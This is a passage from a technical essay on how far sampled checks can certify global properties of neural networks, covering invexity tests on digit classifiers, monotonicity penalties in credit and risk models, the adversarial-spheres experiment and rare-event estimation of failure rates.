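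In an image of pure static, all the patches are statistically alike, so this average should vary little from one image to the next. If its typical value is well above zero, nearly all the static images pass, and if it is well below, nearly all fail. On this account, testing a million random points is almost the same as repeating one test a million times.

Some other networks also put most or all noise images in one class. Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, trained a small convolutional network on MNIST to 99.2% accuracy and gave it a million images of white noise. It classified most of them as 8, which they suggest may be because an 8 shares a lot of structure with other digits. They also gave a million images of patterned noise to seven networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Two of the seven put every noise image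 in the same class.

This is only an analogy, because a network's prediction on noise is not the same as its outward slope there. The digit with a random pass rate of zero is also 8, which may be a coincidence.

The explanation also depends on a guess, because Sapkota and Bhattarai don't say how they drew the random points. The obvious choice is to draw each pixel uniformly between 0 and 1, but many programs rescale images before training, and others draw random inputs from a bell curve, which would put many of the points outside the cube of possible images. A rate of 28.6% has no definite meaning unless the distribution is known.

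The random points probably also lie far from where training enforced the condition. For the digits, the penalty was applied to training images and blends of them, which are mostly black, while random points look like static.

### What the clean runs bound

Thirteen of the networks had no failures among the million random points. For each, the zero-failure bound implies, with 95% confidence, that a random point from the same distribution has at most about a three-in-a-million chance of violating the property. Correcting for selecting these thirteen from 30 results raises the bound to about 6.4 in a million.

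For real pictures, only the 10,000 test images count, because training had already applied the penalty to the other images. Using N = 1,070,000 for the eight networks that passed everywhere would be wrong, since that pool mixes two distributions. Eighteen networks had no image failures, so for each of them the upper bound on the failure rate for new pictures of the same kind is 0.0003, or 0.00064 with the correction for 30 networks. This assumes that nobody used the test images to choose settings. Although the classifier is meant for pictures, the bound for them is about a hundred times weaker than the one for random points.

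When some images failed, the tables don't separate training images from test images. In the worst case, if all ten failures of the convolutional digit-4 network were test images, the violation rate on new digits could be as high as 0.17%, at the same confidence level.

### A violation next to the centre

Eight networks passed at all 1,070,000 points, but a proof that requires no data shows that the radial condition almost certainly fails for every one of them.

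Each network's score g is piecewise linear. If the centre x* lies inside one of the linear regions, g has a constant gradient w on any ball around x* small enough to fit inside that region.

1. Everywhere in the ball the gradient is w, so the radial product at x is w·(x − x*).
2. The point opposite x, on the other side of the centre, is 2x* − x. Its radial product is w·(x* − x), which is the same number with the opposite sign.
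3. If w is not zero, then whenever a point in the ball passes, the opposite point fails. The product is negative on exactly half of the ball.
4. If w is zero, the product is zero throughout the ball. The condition requires it to be greater than zero, so the whole ball fails.

Either way, the violation set has positive volume, so a uniformly sampled point has a nonzero probability of violating the property. The pass rate can still be 100% because that volume can be extremely small. If the ball has radius 0.1, half of it fills less than 10^−1436 of the image cube. A checker who knew x* would need only two evaluations, because at least one of the points x* + d and x* − d fails for any sufficiently small step d.

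The first of the argument's three assumptions is that the score is piecewise-linear. Sapkota and Bhattarai list LeakyReLU for all their classification networks, and averaging over positions in the convolutional ones is linear. If the program applied a smooth increasing function to the output before measuring the slope, the signs would not change.

The second is that the centre, x*, lies inside the domain. If training moved x* out of the image cube, a small ball around it would contain no images, so the violation would involve only inputs that can never occur.

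The third is that x* does not lie on a kink. A kink can be a real exception, because the function |x| with its centre at 0 satisfies the condition at every other point. But such exceptions are harder to produce in higher dimensions. For g to rise in every direction from x* in 784 dimensions, at least 784 units must switch slopes exactly there. With fewer, g is linear near x* along some line through it, so g can't rise both ways along that line. The convolutional networks have several thousand units, so they could have such a point, but training moves the centre in finite steps and would be very unlikely to land on one.

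The fully connected networks have only 300 hidden units, so the exception can't occur for them. This also follows more directly from their first layer, which reduces the 784 pixels to 200 weighted sums. The image can therefore change in at least 584 independent directions without changing those sums or the score. Along a ray from x* in any of these directions, g is constant, but the condition requires it to rise. If x* is inside a linear region, that region also extends across the cube in all these directions, so it is much larger than the small ball in the proof.

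### What this violation does and doesn't refute

A failure of the radial condition does not refute invexity, even near the centre. The function |x − 0.1| is convex, and therefore invex. With the centre at 0, it fails the condition between 0 and 0.1 only because its minimum is at 0.1, so it decreases as x moves outward over that interval.

Moving the centre doesn't always solve the problem. Nishioka's invex function x − y² has no minimum on the plane, so it fails the radial condition about every centre.

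The class region can also remain star-shaped despite the failure. Suppose the condition holds everywhere outside a small ball around x*, and the classifier's threshold is higher than every value of the score g in the ball. Along a straight path from any image in the class region to x*, the score falls until the path enters the ball, then stays below the threshold. The whole path therefore lies in the region. For these networks, it might be useful to report that the condition holds outside a stated ball, along with the largest score inside it.

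A million draws can also miss a wide violating region. Suppose the score is g(x) = |x − m|, the distance from an image m, so it rises in every direction from m, but the checker uses a different centre x*. The radial product is negative exactly inside the ball whose diameter is the segment from x* to m, because that is where the lines from x to m and from x to x* form an obtuse angle. If m and x* are 10 apart, almost as far as two typical random images, this ball has radius 5 but fills at most about 10^−105 of the cube. A uniform check would pass at every sampled point even though the score falls all the way from x* to the true minimum 10 units away, so a clean run does not locate the minimum.

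### Another function with the same gradients

A test with no failures seems to show more if one accepts Sapkota and Bhattarai's suggestion that some invex function has the same gradients as the classifier at every point tested.

The existence claim is correct for any finite set of points that pass. One can build such a function ray by ray, starting from x*. At each checked point, the outward slope must equal the observed slope, which is positive. Elsewhere on the ray, the slope can take any positive value, as long as it changes smoothly from one ray to the next. By letting the slopes differ between neighbouring rays, one can also match the sideways part of each observed gradient. The resulting function rises along every ray, so it satisfies the radial condition everywhere and is invex.

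The construction never uses the trained network away from the checked points, though. It works for any function that passes there, including ones that are not invex. Consider

g(x) = x²/2 − (5/2π) cos(2πx),

whose slope is x + 5 sin(2πx). At every whole number the sine is zero, so the slope is x, exactly as for the parabola x²/2. A checker with the centre at 0 who tests every whole number from −100 to 100, apart from the centre, gets 200 passes out of 200. And there is indeed an invex function with the same gradients at all those points, namely the parabola. But g has a false minimum near x = 0.97, where its value is about −0.31, compared with −0.80 at x = 0.

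The digit-8 convolutional network passed at all 70,000 images, so by this argument some invex function has the same gradients at all of them. The trained network still fails at practically every random point. Adding more passing points wouldn't fix this, because for the eight networks with no failures the argument covers all 1,070,000 points, and the condition still fails next to the centre. The argument would help only if something kept the network close to the invex function between the points, such as a limit on how fast its gradient can change.

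Sapkota and Bhattarai add that the network can be called locally invex around the training points. This is true of the network itself, but it is a weak claim. If a training image lies inside a linear region where the gradient is not zero, that region has no stationary points, and the same holds for an ordinary network trained without any penalty. How far the guarantee extends depends on the distance from the image to the nearest kink, which the check doesn't measure.

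## Monotonicity: the answer depends on where one samples

Sapkota and Bhattarai's digit classifiers could pass on every image and fail on most random points, but their experiment didn't show how much this depended on where they applied the penalty. Monteiro, Ahmed and colleagues tested this in *Monotonicity Regularization* (2022), using a simpler property, monotonicity. They trained the same network with the same penalty, changing only the points where they applied it, and counted violations at random points and on real data.

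### What lenders and employers ask for

A score is partially monotonic if it never falls when certain chosen features rise and all the other features stay the same. If M is the set of chosen features and f is differentiable, this holds exactly when

∂f/∂xᵢ ≥ 0 for every feature i in M and every input x.

The sign is reversed for a feature that should lower the score, such as income in a model of default risk. A single failure disproves monotonicity, whereas a failure of the radial condition does not disprove invexity.

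Monteiro and colleagues give the example of two job applicants who differ only in years of experience. The more experienced one should never get the lower score. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2020) adds a security concern. If the score falls somewhere as quality rises, people can get a higher score by offering something worse. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (Tan, 2026), which deals with credit scoring, treats a model that breaks monotonicity at any input as inadmissible, however accurate it is. Tan presents this as a commitment worth adopting, since supervisors ask for sound and explainable models but don't require monotonicity in this strict form.

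### One penalty, three sets of points

Monteiro and colleagues used three data sets. COMPAS contains the criminal records of people arrested in Florida and is used to predict who will reoffend within two years. It has 13 features, four of them monotonic. These four are counts of earlier offences, and an increase in any of them should never lower the predicted risk. Loan Lending Club concerns loan defaults and has 28 features, five of them monotonic. Blog Feedback is used to predict how many comments a blog post will receive and has 276 features, eight of them monotonic.

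The penalty at a point is the sum, over the monotonic features, of max(0, −∂f/∂xᵢ)². It is zero where the condition holds and grows with the steepness of any slope in the wrong direction. Training minimises the prediction error plus a multiple of the average penalty. The experiment compared three ways of choosing the points for that average:

- **Random points:** 1,024 fresh uniform draws from the whole input box at each training step, as Liu and colleagues had done.
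- **Training points:** the batch of real examples that the network is learning from at that step.
- **Mixtures:** points on the line segments between pairs, with the pairs drawn from a pool that is half real examples and half random points. About half of these segments join a real example to a random point.

An earlier workshop paper, *Not Too Close and Not Too Far*, gives the remaining settings, including batches of 256 examples and a penalty weight of 10,000. For each data set and each choice of points, Monteiro and colleagues trained 20 networks. They also trained 20 without a penalty. They measured the violation rate (100% minus the pass rate) at 10,000 uniform random points, on the training set and on the test set. The table gives the averages over the 20 networks, in percent.

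| Where the penalty applied | COMPAS: random points | COMPAS: training set | Loans: random points | Loans: training set | Blogs: random points | Blogs: training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 55.45 | 92.98 | 99.11 | 100.00 | 76.17 | 78.67 |
| Random points | 0.01 | 2.08 | 0.00 | 7.23 | 0.05 | 78.59 |
| Training points | 6.41 | 0.00 | 14.47 | 0.01 | 3.86 | 0.01 |
| Mixtures | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

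The most striking results are for the blog data, where networks trained with the penalty at random points violated the condition at only 0.05% of random points but at 78.59% of the training posts. Networks trained without the penalty violated it at 78.67% of those posts. The penalty had nearly eliminated violations at random points but made almost no difference on the posts. Testing only random points would have given a pass rate of 99.95%.

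On the loan data, a model trained with the penalty at training points violates monotonicity at 0.01% of those points and 14.47% of random points. Applying the penalty at the mixtures brings both rates close to zero.

Test-set rates are within half a percentage point of the training-set rates for all the penalised networks, so the improvement carries over to new examples of the same kind. When the penalty is applied at training points, the test-set rates are 0.00%, 0.04% and 0.02%.

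A network's test accuracy does not indicate how often it violates monotonicity. On COMPAS, all four groups of networks have average test accuracies between 68.0% and 68.5%, but their violation rates on the test set range from zero to 93%.

The networks also differ widely from one another, which the averages don't show. For loan networks trained with the penalty at random points, the 95% interval for the training-set rate is 7.23% plus or minus 7.76 points. With 20 networks, that implies a standard deviation of about 17 points, so some must have been far worse than the average. Anyone who trains a single network this way therefore needs to check that network.

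Monteiro and colleagues conclude that "monotonicity is achieved in the regions where it is enforced". Their results support this if "achieved" means a low violation rate among points drawn from those regions.

### Why the random points missed the data

Their explanation is that uniformly random points in high dimensions mostly lie near the surface of the region sampled. In a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions, a uniformly random point lies farther than r from the centre with probability 1 − rⁿ. The outermost 1% of the radius therefore contains about 12% of random points in 13 dimensions and 94% in 276 dimensions. In high dimensions, a penalty at uniform random points acts almost entirely near the surface, while the data may lie elsewhere.

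Mixing fills in the interior. If one draws a random point of the ball and then moves it a random fraction of the way to the centre, its distance from the centre is spread almost evenly between 0 and 1 when n is large. (Monteiro and colleagues give the probability of ending up beyond r as (1 − rⁿ)(1 − r), in the paper's supplement. This isn't quite right, but the correct expression also approaches 1 − r.)

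Distance from the centre may be only part of the explanation, because the input domain in these experiments is a box, and the MNIST digits lie farther from the centre of their box than random images do. The other reason Monteiro and colleagues give seems stronger. Real data tend to lie near surfaces of much lower dimension than the space around them. The features of a real loan application or blog post are related, but a uniform draw picks each feature independently, so random draws almost never resemble real examples.

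The supplement also describes a test on artificial data with 100 to 500 features, a fifth of them monotonic. The test data came from a shifted distribution, to imitate a change in conditions after training. When the penalty was applied at random points, violations at random points stayed at or below 0.02%, but on the shifted test data they rose from 3.49% with 100 features to 19.90% with 500. When the penalty was applied at mixtures, they stayed between 0.26% and 0.44%.

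Most of the rise in the violation rate from 3.49% to 19.90% could come from the increase in monotonic features, from 20 to 100, rather than from the higher dimension itself. A point fails if the derivative with respect to any one of these features is negative. If each derivative failed independently at the rate seen in the smallest setting, 100 of them would produce a violation rate of about 16%.

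### What the near-zero rates leave open

Some of the networks trained on mixtures are certainly not monotonic. The blog test set has 6,968 posts in Liu and colleagues' version of the data, so the networks' average violation rate of 0.02% on that set amounts to one or two posts per network. Even an entry of 0.00% for random points could include up to nine failures, because it is an average over 200,000 checks, rounded to two decimal places.

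If a network has no failures in testing, the upper bound on its violation rate is 0.03% for random points and 0.24% for new people in COMPAS. The COMPAS bound is higher because the test set has only 1,235 people.

Both limits concern typical points of their kind. The experiment didn't search for the worst ones or measure violations among the mixtures in between. The mixtures also don't cover every input that matters to an applicant. A rejected applicant may ask what would have happened with a higher income and everything else the same, but moving from a real example towards a random point changes all the features at once. If the change in income is large, that hypothetical applicant may be unlike both the real data and the random points.

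In Tan's experiments, the violation rate for the same networks depended heavily on how the test pairs were chosen. The inputs are artificial histories of financial exposure, such as how much of a credit limit a borrower used over time. The risk score should never fall when any exposure in the history rises, so each check compares two histories, one of which is at least as high as the other throughout. In one setting, recurrent networks (which read a history step by step) trained with a monotonicity penalty violated the condition on 6.3% of random pairs, 30.7% of pairs found by an adversarial search for violations, and 34.3% of pairs that differed in a single exposure value. The rate may be lower on random pairs because correct responses to some exposures can cancel out a wrong response to another. Tan notes that a heavier penalty would lower these rates but also reduce accuracy somewhat.

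Sharma and Wehrheim (2020), in *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*, compared random and directed testing on 90 models, produced by nine learning algorithms on ten data sets. Their directed method fits a decision tree to the model's outputs and uses a solver for logical and numerical constraints to find a pair of inputs on which the tree violates monotonicity. It then tests that pair on the real model. If the model doesn't violate monotonicity on the pair, the method uses the pair to improve the tree.

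With a limit of about 1,000 test pairs per model, this method found violations in 68 models. A random method that spreads its test pairs widely found them in 58, and a standard random testing tool in 42. The directed method still missed violations in nine models where at least one random method found them, mostly because the tree imitated the model poorly. So a failed search does not prove monotonicity either, unless it covers every possibility.

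### Training on counterexamples

Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020) apply a solver to the network in *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*. For each data point, the solver searches all inputs that differ from it only in the monotonic features and returns the worst violation, if there is one. This can find violations that a gradient check at the same point would miss. Suppose an applicant's score rises with income at 40,000 but is lower at 90,000 than at 40,000. A gradient check at 40,000 passes, but the solver finds the drop.

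In networks trained without a monotonicity penalty, the share of test points with such a counterexample ranged from 1.4% for capital gains in a model of income to 98.9% for blood pressure and cholesterol together in a model of heart disease.

Sivaraman and colleagues then added the counterexamples, with corrected labels, to the training data and retrained, repeating this for 40 rounds. On average, this reduced the number of counterexamples on the test data by 62%. It eliminated them in only one of the 11 combinations of data set and features. Counterexamples also remained on the training data in all but one combination, even though the solver had searched from those points in every round.

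The method therefore guarantees monotonicity by changing the prediction. For an input x, the solver finds the highest score among all inputs whose monotonic features are no larger than those of x and whose other features are the same, and the system returns that score. Raising a monotonic feature only adds inputs to this set, so the maximum can't fall. This "envelope" is monotonic for any network, and its accuracy was close to the original network's.

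Every prediction requires a solver run, which took a few seconds on the small networks tested. Searching for the worst violating pair anywhere in the domain took 48 minutes for one feature.

### Certifying the whole domain

Liu and colleagues prove monotonicity once, after training. Consider a network with one hidden layer,

f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ).

The network's derivative in feature ℓ is Σᵢ aᵢ wᵢℓ zᵢ, where zᵢ is 1 if hidden unit i is on and 0 if it is off. The derivative therefore depends on x only through which units are on. Finding its minimum over the input box is a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. If the minimum is at least zero for every monotonic feature, the network is monotonic throughout the box. The solver can stop before finding the exact minimum if it has a lower bound of at least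 zero.

Training alternates with this test. If a network fails, they multiply the penalty's weight by ten and train again. The penalty uses 1,024 new random points per step, which adds up to millions of points over thousands of steps. They expected these points to "well cover the input domain", but with the original penalty, the minimum found by the solver was always slightly below zero.

One likely reason is that the penalty is squared, so it corrects very small violations only weakly. Liu and colleagues solved the problem by adding a small margin b. Their printed formula, max(b, −∂f/∂xᵢ)², would tolerate slopes down to −b, so it is probably a misprint for one that requires slopes of at least b. A slope slightly below zero might never change a loan decision, but it disproves monotonicity, and applying the penalty at millions of random points had not removed it.

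Monteiro and colleagues tested Liu and colleagues' random-point penalty without the certification step, so the 78.59% in the blog results measures what the penalty achieves alone. A network that passed certification would have no violations on blog posts inside the certified box. Liu and colleagues warned that sampling could fail with 276 features, and they added a layer that compresses the non-monotonic features to ten numbers.

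They also show why inspecting individual cases is not enough. For one person in COMPAS, their penalised network's risk score behaved correctly when they varied each of the four monotonic features separately. But lowering several of them together produced a higher risk score. A simple function with the same fault is

f(x, y) = x + y + 3(1 − x)(1 − y)

for x and y between 0 and 1. Starting from (1, 1), where f = 2, lowering either feature alone lowers the score. Lowering both to zero raises it to 3.

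Certification took less than four seconds for networks with 100 hidden units, but the direct method is impractical for deeper ones. Solvers could not finish within an hour on a network with three hidden layers of 20 units. Liu and colleagues therefore divide a deep network into two-layer blocks and require each block to be monotonic. This guarantees that the whole network is monotonic, but some monotonic networks fail the requirement, so they also train the blocks to meet it. The certified networks were at least as accurate as the other monotonic methods in their comparison. On COMPAS, their accuracy was 68.8%, against 68.5% for the best alternative.

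### Recent work

Penalties are still used, sometimes with claims that sampling can't support. *CAT Bond Pricing with Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (2026) adds one to a model that prices catastrophe bonds, whose price should never rise with two of the inputs or fall with a third. The penalty is an expectation over the whole input domain, and the paper argues that a value of zero guarantees no violations anywhere. This is correct for the exact expectation if the slopes are continuous and every neighbourhood has positive probability. But an average over finitely many points can be zero while the expectation is positive, and Liu and colleagues call the exact value of their very similar penalty intractable.

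Salim, Yu and Zhao's *DIM* (2025) computes its penalty only on the training batch. It fits a straight line to the network's predictions as a function of one feature and counts a violation wherever the predictions rise more slowly than the line. A curve that rises steeply and then flattens, such as a square root, is monotonic but incurs this penalty. The penalty therefore doesn't measure how often monotonicity fails, though a low value may help prediction, which is the method's main purpose.

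Sampled checks can also form part of a proof. *A mathematical certification for positivity conditions in Neural Networks* (2024) combines checks at chosen points with a limit on how much the derivatives can change between them. Its method adds points until it produces either a certificate or a counterexample.

Several recent designs avoid the problem by making the model monotonic for every possible setting of its weights. Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, do this for networks that learn a separate curve for each connection. Tan does it for exposure histories and still tests the result by sampling. Each of the models that are monotonic by construction had no violations on 128,724 pairs.

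When monotonicity has been proved, such a test mainly checks whether the software matches the mathematics, which is still worth checking. Sharma and Wehrheim's study included ten models built with LightGBM, a widely used program for building ensembles of decision trees, with its monotonicity constraints switched on. Neither random method found a violation in any of them, but the solver-guided search found violations in two.

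## Two concentric spheres: twenty million passes and errors close by

The networks that Monteiro and colleagues trained could pass at random points and fail on real data because the two kinds of points lie in different places. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) avoided this difficulty in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* by drawing the training and test points from the same distribution. They also knew the right answer at every input. The global property is that the network classifies every possible point correctly, so the violation set is the set of its errors.

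The network has to tell which of two spheres a point lies on. Both spheres are centered on the origin in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and half of the points lie on each. To generate a point, one draws 500 numbers from a bell curve and rescales the list to length 1 or 1.3. The problem has an easy solution. Głuch and Urbanke (2019) point out in *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* that a classifier that measures the length and splits at 1.15 makes no errors, even if someone shifts the input by up to 0.15.

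Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, then tested it on 10 million new points from each sphere and saw no errors. The zero-failure bound for 20 million points is 1.5 in 10 million. The paper describes the error rate as less than 1 in 10 million, which is slightly too strong. A network with exactly that rate would still make no errors on 20 million points about 14% of the time.

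### Searching along the sphere

They also looked for errors by adversarial search. Starting from a random point that the network classifies correctly, the program computes how the loss changes with the input and takes a small step that increases the loss. It then rescales the point to its original length, which keeps it on the same sphere, so the correct label doesn't change. The program repeats these steps up to 1,000 times and stops at the first error.

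On the inner sphere, the errors found this way were on average 0.18 from the starting point, an angle of about 10 degrees. Two random points on that sphere are typically 1.41 apart, and the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart, an angle of 77 degrees.

Random draws miss these errors because a random point spreads its length over 500 dimensions. Its component in any fixed direction averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√500, or about 0.045, so a component of 0.18 is four standard deviations from the mean. A search that follows the gradient can find these errors because it can put its whole displacement into the direction the gradient gives.

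Points four standard deviations out are still too common to explain a run with no errors. If every inner-sphere point with a component above 0.18 in some fixed direction were an error, more than 200 of the 10 million draws would have been errors. The errors must therefore take up much less of the sphere than that, while still lying close to most of it.

In a random two-dimensional slice through the origin, the network's boundary is almost a perfect circle between the two spheres, but in a slice through the origin and two of the worst errors the search found, the network misclassifies the entire outer circle.

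### A network that 500 coefficients settle

For the ReLU network, nobody knows the true error rate. Gilmer and colleagues therefore also trained a simpler network whose errors they could work out from its weights. Each of its 1,000 hidden units squares a weighted sum of the inputs, and the output adds up the squares, rescales the total and adds a constant. After a rotation of the input, which doesn't affect the spheres, the score is

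α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² − 1,

where a positive score means "outer sphere". The point at distance 1 along axis i has score αᵢ − 1, so the network gets it wrong if αᵢ is above 1. The point at distance 1.3 has score 1.69αᵢ − 1, which is wrong if αᵢ is below 1/1.69, or about 0.59. If all 500 coefficients lie between 0.59 and 1, the network is right everywhere on both spheres, because the weighted sum is then at most 1 on the inner sphere and at least 1 on the outer one. Checking 500 numbers settles the global property completely.

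A network trained on 50 million points had all 500 coefficients in the right range, but one trained on only a million had 325 wrong. The second network also made no errors on 20 million fresh points, and the paper's text gives its error rate as about 10^−20. A figure caption in the same paper describes a network trained on a million points with 394 wrong coefficients and an error rate of 10^−11. These numbers presumably come from two different training runs, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

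The error rates come from a short calculation. Let u be a list of 500 independent draws from a standard bell curve, so that u divided by its length is a random point on the inner sphere. The network misclassifies that point if Σ(αᵢ − 1)uᵢ² is positive. This sum has mean m = Σ(αᵢ − 1) and variance s² = 2Σ(αᵢ − 1)². With 500 terms it is roughly normal, so the error rate is about Φ(m/s), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. (The formula in the paper's main text has the wrong sign and lacks a square root, but the appendix has it right.)

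Suppose that half of the coefficients are 1.2 and the other half 0.4, so that every one is wrong. Then m = −100 and s ≈ 14.1, and the formula gives an error rate of about 8 × 10^−13. The exact rate is lower, about 10^−17, because the normal approximation is inaccurate this far into the tail. The 10^−20 and 10^−11 figures are rough for the same reason. At a typical point, the coefficients that are too large offset those that are too small.

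Yet almost every point on the inner sphere is within about 0.26 of one of this imaginary network's errors, although a random draw hits an error only once in 10^17 tries. A point on the inner sphere is an error if its first 250 coordinates account for more than three quarters of its squared length. In a typical point they account for half. Turning the point by 15 degrees is enough to raise that share to three quarters, and it moves the point by 0.26.

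More training can create errors. Gilmer and colleagues started one quadratic network with all its coefficients correct and trained it further. The average loss fell, but the worst-case loss rose quickly, and after 1,000 steps the search could find errors. Training minimises the average loss, which hardly depends on such rare points.

Another experiment used a quadratic network with 1,000 hidden units on a problem in 2,000 dimensions. At least 1,000 of the network's coefficients must be zero however it is trained, so it must misclassify some points on the outer sphere. Its estimated error rate there was still only 10^−9.

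### How far away the nearest error can be

The main theorem in the paper connects the error rate with the distance to the nearest error. Let p be a model's accuracy on the inner sphere, at least one half, and let d be the average distance from a random point of that sphere to the nearest error on it. Then d is at most of order

Φ⁻¹(p)/√n,

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The theorem doesn't depend on the type of model or how anyone trained it.

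The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality, a result about which shape of a given size has the least surface or the fewest neighbours. If errors cover 1% of the sphere, they are farthest from the other points when they form a single round cap, as Figiel, Lindenstrauss and Milman proved in 1977. Scattered errors are closer to the rest.

A cap covering 1% of the sphere and centered on the first axis contains all points whose first coordinate exceeds some height h. In 500 dimensions, that coordinate is roughly normal with standard deviation 1/√500 ≈ 0.045. The top 1% of a normal distribution starts 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, so h = 2.33/√500 ≈ 0.104. A typical point has a first coordinate near zero, so it is about 0.104 from the cap. Any model that misclassifies 1% of the inner sphere therefore has an error within about 0.104 of an average point. On an ordinary circle, errors could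 fill 1% of the circumference and be more than 1.2 away on average.

Doubling the distance to the nearest error, to 0.208, would require the error rate to fall from 1% to less than two in a million. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with eight layers and 29 million parameters. Wherever they could measure the error rate by sampling, the distance to the nearest error was close to the theoretical maximum.

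This means that when 99% of the points on such a sphere pass, nearly all of the passing points still have a failure close by. The theorem doesn't support that conclusion after a run with no failures, because the error rate could be zero.

### From spheres to images

Gilmer and colleagues found errors only in high dimensions. With the same training procedure in 10 to 90 dimensions, the search eventually failed to find an error from any of the 100 starting points, though they note that this doesn't prove there were none. In 100 dimensions, it found errors at a distance of about 0.7. But the quadratic network that learned all its coefficients correctly shows that high dimension alone doesn't make errors inevitable.

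The isoperimetric argument also works for some other distributions. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey, mentions that researchers have extended it to the unit cube, among other spaces, which covers uniformly random images. One can produce each pixel by applying Φ, the normal cumulative distribution function, to a standard normal variable, which shrinks distances by a factor of at least 2.5. If a condition fails with 1% probability, the average distance to a failure is at most 2.33 for the normal variables, and therefore at most 0.93 for random images. Two random images are about 11.4 apart on average. But this limit applies to images of static, and the digits could be much farther from any failure.

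The theorem fails for MNIST digits. Gilmer and colleagues took the direction in which the images vary most and counted the 1% farthest out along it as errors. The average distance from a test image to this region is 6.59. No trained network has this error set, but its existence rules out any theorem that would force the average distance below 6.59 whenever the error rate on MNIST is 1%. The distance also varies among real networks. An ordinary convolutional network had an error rate of 0.7% and an average distance of 1.3. A network that other researchers had trained on adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to cause errors) had a higher error rate, 1.4%, but an estimated distance of 5.0.

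Later work mostly agrees that the spheres don't explain the errors of image classifiers. *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (2020) says that the theoretical papers offered no experiments showing that their assumptions hold for real data. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, had already estimated from the images how far errors could be from the rest of the data. In most settings, the best networks were much less robust than this limit allows, so something else must contribute to their errors. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) used a more precise method and concluded that the geometry should not be considered the main cause of errors on the image collections it tested.

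*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) gives some evidence on the other side. It studies photographs with random noise added, for which the isoperimetric limit is known exactly. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training made networks more robust to small changes mainly by lowering their error rate in noise. The spheres would suggest this kind of link between error rate and distance, but the result applies only to the noise around an image, not to the distribution of images.

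Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann (2021) give a reason for caution about the spheres themselves. In *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*, they studied a related failure, in which a network classifies fresh points well but misclassifies every training point once it is moved straight across to the other sphere. They traced the failure to combining this data set with a network that relies on angles rather than lengths, and fixed it by increasing one constant in the output layer. They doubt that the failure matters for more realistic data.

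The experiment is best read as a counterexample. It shows that a classifier can make no errors on millions of points drawn from exactly the right distribution and still have errors close to such points. It doesn't show how close an image classifier's errors are.

### Estimating failure rates far below 1/N

A search can find errors but doesn't measure how common they are, and plain sampling of N points can't measure error rates much below 1/N. Engineers have long used rare-event simulation to estimate similarly small probabilities of structural collapse. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) adapted one such method, adaptive multilevel splitting, to neural networks.

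The method needs a score that is zero or more when an input violates the property and rises towards zero as an input gets closer to a violation. For a classifier, this can be the highest output for any wrong class minus the output for the right one. With the settings Webb and colleagues chose, the method works as follows.

1. Draw 10,000 inputs from the sampling distribution and compute their scores.
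2. Find the level that the top 10% of them reach, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 inputs again.
4. Move each copy by 1,000 small random steps, rejecting any step that would take it below the level. This turns the copies into nearly independent draws from the inputs above the level.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches zero, and multiply the fractions that survived.

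Each round multiplies the estimate by about 0.1. The hypothetical quadratic network with coefficients 1.2 and 0.4 has an error rate of 10^−17, so estimating it would take about 17 rounds, or about 170 million evaluations. Plain sampling would need around 10^17 evaluations to find a single error.

Webb and colleagues tested this on a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that, of 500 properties of the network, 172 had violations and 328 had none. Plain sampling with 10 billion draws found no violation for eight of the 172. Splitting found violations for all 172, typically in about three seconds per property, compared with three minutes for plain sampling. For the more common violations, where both methods worked, their estimates agreed. The estimates also agreed on a network with about two million parameters that classifies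 photographs.

Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, made the method require much less computation and turned it into a test. The user chooses a critical failure probability and an acceptable risk of wrongly certifying a network that exceeds it. The program can keep as few as two inputs. With two, each step replaces the lower-scoring input with a copy of the other, then changes the copy through about 50 random moves that must keep its score above the discarded one. If no violation has appeared after a fixed number of steps, the network passes.

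For a critical probability p of 10^−10 and a risk of 1%, the number of steps is 64, or roughly 3,200 evaluations of the network. The zero-failure calculation would require 46 billion evaluations. For a p of 10^−30, the number of steps rises only to 167, because it grows with the logarithm of 1/p.

### Why an estimate of zero is not a proof

If a violation is impossible, the levels never reach zero and the splitting method would run forever. Webb and colleagues therefore stop it when the running estimate falls below a cut-off and report zero. In one of their experiments the cut-off was e^−250, or about 10^−109. The violations next to the centre of an invex digit network can fill less than 10^−1436 of the image cube, which is far below that cut-off. Webb and colleagues warn that the method may miss counterexamples whose probability is below the cut-off or exactly zero. They recommend it where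 failures arise by chance, not where someone is looking for them.

The estimate can also be zero when violations are far more common than the critical value of 10^−10. The method moves towards higher scores, so it can miss violations if the scores around them don't rise towards them. Suppose a network has a violation set of probability one in a million, at a random place where the surrounding scores give the method no such direction. The test with fewer evaluations (3,200) would hit this set with a probability of at most about 0.3%. It would almost always pass the network, even though the failure probability is 10,000 times the critical value.

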